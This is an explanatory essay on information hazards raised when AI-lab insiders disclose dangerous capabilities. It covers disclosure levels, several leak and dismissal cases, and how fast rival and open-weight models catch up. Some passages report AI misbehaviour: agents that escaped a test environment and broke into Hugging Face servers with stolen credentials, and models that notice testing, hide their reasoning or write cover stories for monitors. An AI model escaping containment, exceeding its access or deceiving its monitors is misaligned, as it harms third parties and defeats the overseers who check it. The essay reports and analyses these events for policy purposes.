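# Information hazards when insiders disclose dangerous AI capabilities

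## What is an information hazard, and how can an insider's warning create one?

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else does. Insiders, meaning current and former employees, contractors and evaluators with non-public knowledge of a lab's systems, may then have to decide whether to warn others. A warning can prompt a response, but the information in it can also cause harm.

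In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier lab is testing an unreleased model. Over a weekend, the model breaks into a replica of a water treatment plant's control system without help. The engineer's manager promises that the company will look into it, and nobody outside the company knows. The engineer could go to the board, a regulator, a security agency or a journalist, and could give any of them a few details or many.

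Something like this may already be happening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at the two companies as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the term as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information has to be true, so if the engineer has misread the test, any resulting panic falls outside the definition. Possible spread counts, so even a confidential memo to a regulator carries some hazard, because it could leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that when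 the government institutes that test AI models share information with each other, each added recipient raises the chance of a leak, which could help rival states catch up faster and let malicious groups misuse what they learn.

The definition does not settle whether anyone should keep quiet. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can hurt people, but explicitly set aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

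Three of Bostrom's types recur in arguments about AI. An idea hazard is harm from a general idea becoming known, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A data hazard is harm from specific details becoming known, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard is harm from drawing notice to something already public but overlooked. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the case of al-Qaeda, which started a bioterror programme because American concern about bioterrorism had suggested the idea. Biological weapons were no secret, but the concern showed al-Qaeda that its enemy feared them.

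Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. If the engineer's company went to court to suppress a vague remark about water plants, the lawsuit might interest attackers more than the remark did.

### Four levels of disclosure

The engineer has to choose what to say as well as whom to tell. The information falls into four levels: existence (that a lab has reached a capability), extent (how strong it is), method (how the lab reached it, or how a user can bring it out) and artefact (the thing itself, such as the model's trained parameters, called weights, or a working attack program).

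| Level | What the engineer would say | What a listener gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "My company has an unreleased model that can break into water plant control systems on its own." | Knowledge that the goal is reachable |
| Extent | "In tests it got into 14 of 20 replica plants, mostly within three hours, and the person running it needed no security training." | A measure of the lab's lead and of how easy an attack would be |
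| Method | "The skill appeared after we trained the model with rewards on simulated plants, and it shows only when several copies work together." | A plan to follow |
| Artefact | "Here are the weights, and the program the model wrote to get in." | The capability itself |

Researchers writing about AI publication make similar distinctions. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list what a scientist can release, from basic results and insights, through detailed results, code and datasets, to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes the hazards posed by a dangerous-capability test's results, its questions, the techniques for drawing the capability out, and the trained model.

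There is some disagreement about which disclosures are dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the line roughly between warning of a risk and sharing methods. It says a company or country may serve its own interest by telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what a lab might give outside evaluators as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Its strongest cautions are about the comprehensive grade, which could expose methods for competitors to copy and details for attackers to exploit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that published results alone could spur investment in new weapons programmes or offensive cyber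 work.

In practice the levels also overlap. The existence sentence above mentions water plants, which already narrows an attacker's search. The engineer could say only "a dangerous cyber capability", but then the water utilities would not know that the warning concerned them. If the engineer attached the test set to prove that the figures were real, this would give other developers material for training their own models. An attempt to document extent would then disclose something closer to method.

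METR, an independent group that tests AI models, faced the same problem as an evaluator in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of those redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

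### How a warning helps rivals

Before the engineer speaks, other labs do not know whether a model can do this, so they spread their staff and computing power over many projects, some of which will fail. They would probably develop the capability eventually. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the developers who spend most on computing generally reach a new capability first, and gains in efficiency then allow more and more others to reproduce it. A warning does harm here by shortening the lead time, which is how long the first developer would be the only one with the capability if nobody disclosed anything.

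Each level of disclosure helps rivals get the capability sooner, in a different way. From the existence sentence, a rival's research director learns that an uncertain project is possible and can move people onto it. Dangerous-capability results often track a model's general ability, so the extent sentence may show a competitor that it is falling behind. It may then sacrifice safety work to catch up, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns. The method sentence spares rivals the search and its dead ends, and the artefact spares them the training as well. More developers then have the capability sooner (proliferation), some of them guard it badly, and the water utilities have less time to prepare.

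No one in this sequence needs to intend harm. Bostrom distinguishes enemies from competitors, who may cause harm without meaning to. A lab that rushes to match the engineer's company may sincerely believe it is the more responsible of the two.

A disclosure can also slow a race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a mathematical model in which each competitor trades safety against performance and a disaster would hurt them all. In the model, when capabilities are revealed, competitors compete less if they discover that they are far apart and harder if they discover that they are close. The engineer's sentence about the extent of the capability could therefore have either effect, depending on a gap between labs that the engineer may have no way of knowing.

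Labs act as though rivals would benefit from their confidential information. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is good evidence that Anthropic believes rivals would benefit, but weaker evidence of how much they would have gained. A company has commercial reasons to keep such information from competitors whether or not its spread would endanger anyone, and Bostrom cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

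### How a warning helps people who want to do harm

There are many ways to do damage, and most attackers do not know which would work. The sentence stating that the capability exists removes some of that uncertainty by identifying water plants as a target and AI as a means.

The attacker next needs a model. The engineer's is available only inside the company, so at first the attacker has nothing to run. That changes if the company releases the model, someone steals it, or another developer publishes a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The method sentence then becomes the more useful one, because a technique that draws a dangerous skill out of one model may work on similar models.

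The attacker must also be able to use what the engineer has disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Detailed instructions and working tools bring less skilled people into that zone. Finally, the attacker has to strike before the defenders have fixed the vulnerability.

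The bare news that something is possible can therefore be very useful to a rival lab with large teams and its own data centres. A lone criminal without those resources can do almost nothing with that news, but can do a good deal with a finished attack program. A state may be able to build the capability and then use it.

### Why an insider is not in an author's position

Much of the thinking on information hazards concerns scientists deciding whether to publish material they control. In 2019, for example, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions and released the model in stages, which it could do because it owned the model.

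The engineer has no such control. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs complained that broad confidentiality agreements barred them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be failing to address them. They also accepted that a warning should not release confidential information unnecessarily. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, separates trade secrets, which another organisation could use to replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Most methods and artefacts are trade secrets in this sense. But trade secrets and dangerous information only partly overlap. The program that breaks into water plants would reveal little about how the company builds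 its models, yet it would still be the worst thing to publish.

An author has usually run the whole experiment, while the engineer has seen a few tests and may not know whether the company has already briefed the government, whether the makers of the control systems are working on a fix, or whether a rival lab found the same thing last month. Even with more access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it.

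Co-authors, reviewers and editors read a paper before the public does, and Lewis and colleagues note that some research funders encourage the scientists they support to consider information hazards. An insider, by contrast, tends to decide alone, because consulting colleagues risks exposing the plan. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains why this is dangerous when several people hold the same secret: whoever most overestimates the benefits of disclosure decides the outcome for all of them.

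Nobody can take a disclosure back. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a technological hazard irretrievably, and that each later citation of a public hazard makes the details easier to find. This is also true of published papers, but their authors hear most objections before publication. An engineer who discloses a dangerous capability hears them afterwards, perhaps without access to the systems and so unable to check or correct what newspapers print.

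### The cost of saying nothing

If the engineer stays quiet, the utilities go on using the same controllers, no agency tests them against this kind of attack, and legislators write rules for the models they know about. LawAI, a legal research group, observes that employees often witness corporate wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it, and that fear of retaliation can keep them from coming forward. If they say nothing, there may be no one else to raise the alarm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early warning system for AI, adds that defenders can often use the same capability. A model that can break into water plants could also help their operators find the flaws.

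Secrecy also has slower harms. Lewis and colleagues note that it raises the risk of accidental misuse by well-intentioned people who do not know what they are handling. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Bostrom, who catalogues information hazards, acknowledges that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge.

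Silence preserves the lead time only until other developers catch up, and that time protects the public only if someone uses it to prepare. How much a warning would help depends on factors that Shevlane and Dafoe set out for scientific publications: whether defenders already know of the problem, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A software flaw may need only an automatic update, but replacing physical equipment at the water plants would take far longer. In that case, the utilities need to hear that the capability exists long before an attacker has it.

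## What have AI insiders revealed so far, and how did the labs respond?

Insiders' public warnings about frontier models have so far described powerful unreleased systems, sometimes with a rough idea of how powerful, without explaining how to build or misuse one. OpenAI's best-known confidentiality disputes with its staff are about what employees told a few outside researchers. A method did reach the press in September 2026, but nobody has publicly established who leaked it.

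### Two early disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later Reuters reported, from two unnamed sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity. The sources also described a project named Q* ("Q-star"), which some at the company thought might be a breakthrough. With a lot of computing power, the Q* model could solve mathematics problems only at the level of schoolchildren, but this made the researchers optimistic about where the approach would lead.

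Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. It reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, but a company spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said the board removed Altman because he had withheld information from it. Altman would not discuss Q* but called it an "unfortunate leak", so at least part of the story was probably true.

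The reports disclosed that Q* existed and roughly how capable it was. Its name also gave outsiders a clue to the method, and many guessed that it combined Q-learning, a technique for training by reward, with A*, a search algorithm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed most of this talk as nonsense and said that nearly every leading lab was already working on planning. Later press reports traced OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, back to Q*. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ten months after the leak. No rival had released a comparable model by then, though some may have started work sooner because of the leak.

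In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future superhuman systems, over an alleged leak. That June he told Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast that he had written a document about the safety and security measures advanced AI would require, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that when he asked what confidential information was left in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced that his team was working to a four-year deadline, so a rival could have guessed at similar dates.

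Aschenbrenner believes another document mattered more. He had called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate in an internal memo, which he also gave to board members. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. On either account, he does not seem to have given the three researchers anything that would help a rival build a model.

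### Warnings addressed to everyone

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

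The published quotations from the posts contain no technical detail, such as a test result or a training technique. Coxon probably left it out deliberately, since a pretraining researcher who had worked at both companies would know a good deal that competitors want. He went slightly further in an interview. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying that models now know when someone is testing them, a behaviour researchers had already described. He also said that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His warning was about where the industry was heading, and it barely disclosed even the existence of a dangerous capability.

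Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for the posts in which Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. The blogger, paddo, attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who agreed with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's official statement pointed to its safeguards, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026). The day before, Amodei had published an essay that called for a slower pace, though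 not for the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested.

This support made the warning more credible, because the head of alignment science was harder for outsiders to discount than someone who had left after four months. But Hubinger and Amodei were confirming a judgement about risk, which an engineer at another company could not use to build anything.

The Axios report of 24 November, in which Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, came closer to describing actual systems. The sources said that recent breakthroughs at Anthropic and OpenAI had shocked researchers, and that rapid advances in areas such as mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some said the most advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. These claims concern whether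 such capabilities and behaviours exist and how far they extend, but include no scores, model names or test descriptions. The sources were just as general about training. They described reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as a main source of the gains, but every frontier lab already uses this method.

These models were hardly a secret by then. Four days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. A rival research director would have learned more about Anthropic's lead from that proof than from anonymous employees. The sources mainly added that employees doubted the models could be released safely. In the replies that Mills quotes, the labs do not deny these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic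 said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and, separately, worked to persuade AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

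On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired all three. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) includes OpenAI's statement that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

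On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave no specifics and, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

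Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three add in the letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

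Wang's account involves no disclosure to outsiders. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

Both sides could be partly right. A company can invite an auditor in and still limit what its staff may tell the auditor, and an employee who follows a team's habits can still break a written rule. They disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the three say that conduct which was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. The three have an obvious interest in describing the material as harmless, as OpenAI does in describing it as sensitive, and neither side has published the material or the rules. Outsiders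 therefore cannot tell whether METR and the other organisations received anything that would have been commercially valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands.

Critics have also pointed to the timing of the firings. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, notes that on 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. On 29 September OpenAI signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and news of the firings came two days later. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not establish why the company fired anyone. OpenAI may want outside audits and also want to control exactly what information is disclosed through them.

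Whatever the reason for the firings, they may make employees less willing to talk to evaluators. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, employees who are unsure of the rules have good reason to tell evaluators less. Aschenbrenner similarly says that he shared safety work with a few outsiders after removing sensitive material, and that he acted within the norms of the time. Coxon spoke publicly, and his chief executive largely agreed with him. He had already resigned, and from a different company, so the comparison is loose. But an employee could reasonably conclude from these cases that going public is no riskier than confiding in an expert, even though confiding in an expert spreads the information far less.

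### A method reaches the press

The three also denied leaking a story about Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming flagship model. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* had revealed that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes data through each layer once, but recurrent depth repeats some layers, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the technique raises concern because part of the model's reasoning happens in internal numbers instead of written steps, so people monitoring it have less to read.

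This disclosure revealed the method, though only in outline. A warning could not easily have left the method out, because the method was the reason for the alarm. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The three researchers wrote that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

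OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an analysis by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Pachocki meant the figure to reassure people, but it also showed competitors roughly how far OpenAI had taken the technique. Raschka doubts that looping is what made Astra harder to monitor. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so writes out fewer steps.

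The news travelled fast. By 3 September 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) was explaining the technique to Chinese readers in detail. Chinese companies then released looped models of their own:

- On 17 November SenseTime released the weights and code of a nine-billion-parameter model. It has 32 layers but runs its middle layers twice, for 56 layers' worth of computation, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026).
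- On 23 November, twelve weeks after the leak, Zhipu announced GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that runs 28 of its layers twice. 新浪网's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), an enthusiastic article on a Chinese news portal, presents OpenAI and Zhipu as betting on the same idea one after the other.

This is the closest any of these cases comes to visible help for rivals, but the evidence is ambiguous. Researchers had published the basic idea in 2018. ByteDance and others had already released looped models with open weights, and the Chinese start-up FaceMind had published a paper on them in June. Zhipu had run a comparison on a smaller model before it built the large one. Neither article describes anyone at SenseTime or Zhipu citing the leak as a reason.

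If the leak did help other labs, it probably worked as an attention hazard, by showing them that OpenAI thought an old idea was good enough for its flagship. But it may not have saved them much time, because OpenAI released Astra within days and Pachocki had promised to share more about its design.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Level | Who received it | Lab's response | Visible help to rivals or misusers |
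|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* reports, 2023 | Existence, rough extent, a hint of method in the name | Reportedly the board, then the press | Altman called it an "unfortunate leak" | None; OpenAI released the first such model itself |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A planning date | Three outside researchers | OpenAI fired him | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Existence, in general terms | Everyone | Amodei largely agreed | None |
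| Axios report, November 2026 | Existence, rough extent | The press | Both labs described precautions | None by early December |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Unknown | Allegedly an outside safety organisation; nobody outside, by Wang's account | OpenAI fired them | None |
| Astra leak, September 2026 | Method, in outline | The press | OpenAI disputed the alarm and added a figure | Similar models within twelve weeks, cause unclear |

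Coxon and the sources for the Axios report set out to warn the public, and they disclosed only the existence and extent of capabilities. The Q* reports did the same, except that the name gave a clue to the method. The Astra leak did reveal a method, but the leaker's motive is unknown, so it may not have been a warning. None of the six cases involved the public release of an artefact.

### Why a missing trace is weak evidence

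The last column of the table is evidence that insiders' disclosures are harmless only to the extent that help to a rival would leave a trace outsiders could see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a disclosure helped a rival, and that one in five such cases would become visible. Finding no trace should then lower the estimate to only about 44% (0.4 divided by 0.9). If four in five cases would become visible, finding no trace would lower it to about 17%.

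The true rate is probably nearer the low end. A research director who moves twenty people onto a project after reading a news story has no reason to announce it. The result may appear a year later as an ordinary product, after several other labs have published similar work. Criminals and governments have stronger reasons to hide what they learned and where they learned it. The recent cases have also had little time to show effects. In early December 2026, Coxon's posts were less than three months old and the Axios report was less than two weeks old, while planning and training a large model can take many months.

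Even a visible trace would not show whether a leak had prompted another lab's work. Zhipu's model appeared at about the time one would expect whether the Astra leak had prompted it or Zhipu had been working on the idea all along. Telling these apart would take internal records, such as the date the company assigned staff to the project.

The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they all reached the news through a resignation, a dismissal or a leak. They would not include an employee who quietly told one regulator or sold a training method to a competitor. People who knew something dangerous may also have decided to say nothing.

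Most of what insiders have revealed was too vague to help anybody much. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people but contained nothing a rival could copy. An employee who is thinking of disclosing a method can therefore learn little from the fact that nobody seems to have copied anything from those posts.

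## How much do rivals gain from learning that a capability exists or how it was reached?

The effects of insiders' leaks on other companies are hard to observe, but labs also disclose capabilities themselves, in product launches and papers, and outsiders can measure how long others took to match them. The intervals range from about two months to nearly two years. They suggest that learning only that a capability exists helps a rival most when the rival had doubted that it was possible or worth the money. Leading labs now seem to have fewer such doubts. Learning the method can save a rival a great deal of work or almost none, depending mainly on how surprising the method is.

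### Three ways the news could help

Disclosing that a capability exists is enough to remove any doubt a rival has that it can be built. The bombing of Hiroshima gave governments this kind of proof about nuclear weapons. Suppose a research director at a rival lab reads that the engineer's company has a model that can break into water plants on its own. If the director had given a $50 million project a one in five chance of working, the expected cost per success would have been $250 million. Once success looks nearly certain, that figure falls towards $50 million. The news would change little for a director who had already put the odds at 95%, because the expected cost would already have been about $53 million.

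The director still has to find a way to do it. If ten training approaches look plausible and each takes a month to try, finding the one that works takes five and a half months on average when they are tested one at a time. Disclosing the method cuts that to one month. A lab with enough computing power could try all ten at once, so disclosure would save it money instead of time. Partial clues also narrow the search, as the name Q* may have done.

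News of a capability can also give a rival a reason to commit money and staff. A director may believe that a project is possible, know roughly how to do it, and still lose computing power to the team that runs the company's main product. A figure such as 14 plants out of 20 would help the director argue for the project, and so would a week of headlines, though neither contains technical knowledge. The extent of the capability usually matters most to this decision, because it shows the rival what it would get for its money and how far behind it is.

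### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier that Rethink Priorities published in 2022, traces how other developers came to have similar models. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, estimated the cost and completion date of each, and consulted about 30 experts.

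By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta gave the model's weights to researchers who applied for them.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers they needed, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improved as they grew. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

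So the news seems to have affected these labs mainly by giving them a reason to commit resources. But in this case it also revealed most of the method, because GPT-3 was largely a much bigger version of GPT-2. Suppose an OpenAI employee had leaked early in 2020 that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 could write working code. The employee might have thought this disclosed only the capability's existence and extent, but a well-equipped rival would hardly have needed to know more.

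How OpenAI announced GPT-3 may also have mattered. It published the paper on 28 May without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and public interest stayed low until mid-July, when early users began posting demonstrations and Google searches for GPT-3 rose sharply. Researchers at DeepMind presumably read the paper in May, so the later excitement cannot explain everything they did. That excitement may have mattered more to the people who controlled their budgets.

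Published methods usually saved smaller groups weeks or a few months. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's published training settings for a smaller model. But it lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, and four weeks because it lacked large enough datasets. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more resources, by only about two weeks. Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings for a model like GPT-3 reduces the computing cost of copying it by 8%.

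Another published finding saved far more computation. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that labs had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. By training a smaller model on more text, a developer could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computation. Both disclosures count as method, yet one saved 8% and the other about two thirds. An insider who describes a training trick may not know whether it will save rivals a little or a lot, especially if the trick is new.

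Knowing that a capability exists or how it was reached doesn't help a developer that cannot afford the computers. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, no university, very small company, independent group or government lab had built a comparable model alone. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for the whole GPT-3 project and that Meta spent about $6 million on computing for its copy. Better chips explain part of the difference, and published insights and software explain some of the rest.

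The study is the best available attempt to quantify these effects, but its estimates are rough. Cottier warns that many of them span a factor of ten and that all his cases come from one narrow field. DeepMind had also begun developing predecessors of Gopher before GPT-3 became public, so some of the seven months may reflect work already under way. The most important limitations for judging insider disclosures are that OpenAI published GPT-3's capabilities and training details together, and that the study excludes leaks because they did not seem to have played a part.

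Gopher also shows how easily outsiders can miss a rival's progress. DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, a full year after building it. During that year, outsiders would have seen no sign at DeepMind that GPT-3 had helped a competitor, even though Gopher was the better model. Cottier thinks this delay, and a shorter one before OpenAI published GPT-3, probably slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

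### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less of the method behind o1, its first reasoning model. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, it published strong results and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitors therefore learned that the capability existed, roughly how strong it was, and the general approach OpenAI had used.

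The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper explaining how it trained the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the model 130 days behind closed models at release, which is exactly the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, which is a short time for a company to work out how to build such a model by itself. But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning, which it later used to train R1. The release of o1 may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more computing power into this research, or DeepSeek may have done so anyway. The dates are consistent with both explanations, and also with some influence from the Q* reports, which appeared 14 months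 before R1.

Whether R1 had caught up depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers cannot see the questions. It finds that open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones, and that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Developers can train towards a test they can see, even unintentionally, so intervals based on public scores probably understate how long copying takes.

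### How far behind rivals are now

Open-weight models are the easiest rivals to measure, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of an open model with the same score became available. By this measure the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out.

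Cyber capabilities, the engineer's concern, seem to spread a little more slowly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models from 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, reports a similar figure for that model. The research group Epoch AI tracks the general gap between open and closed models.

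| Source | Models and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days |
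| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best American open model, general | 177 days |

These figures are less certain for harder tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short exercises in particular cyber skills. On a simulated attack that required 32 steps across a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not match a seven-month-old model that was not a leader in cyber skills when it came out. The institute treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but breaking into a water plant is more like the long attack than the short exercises.

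AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. One of these was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own, and says GLM-5.3 also has strong capabilities of this kind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In May, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

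### What the gaps say about a warning

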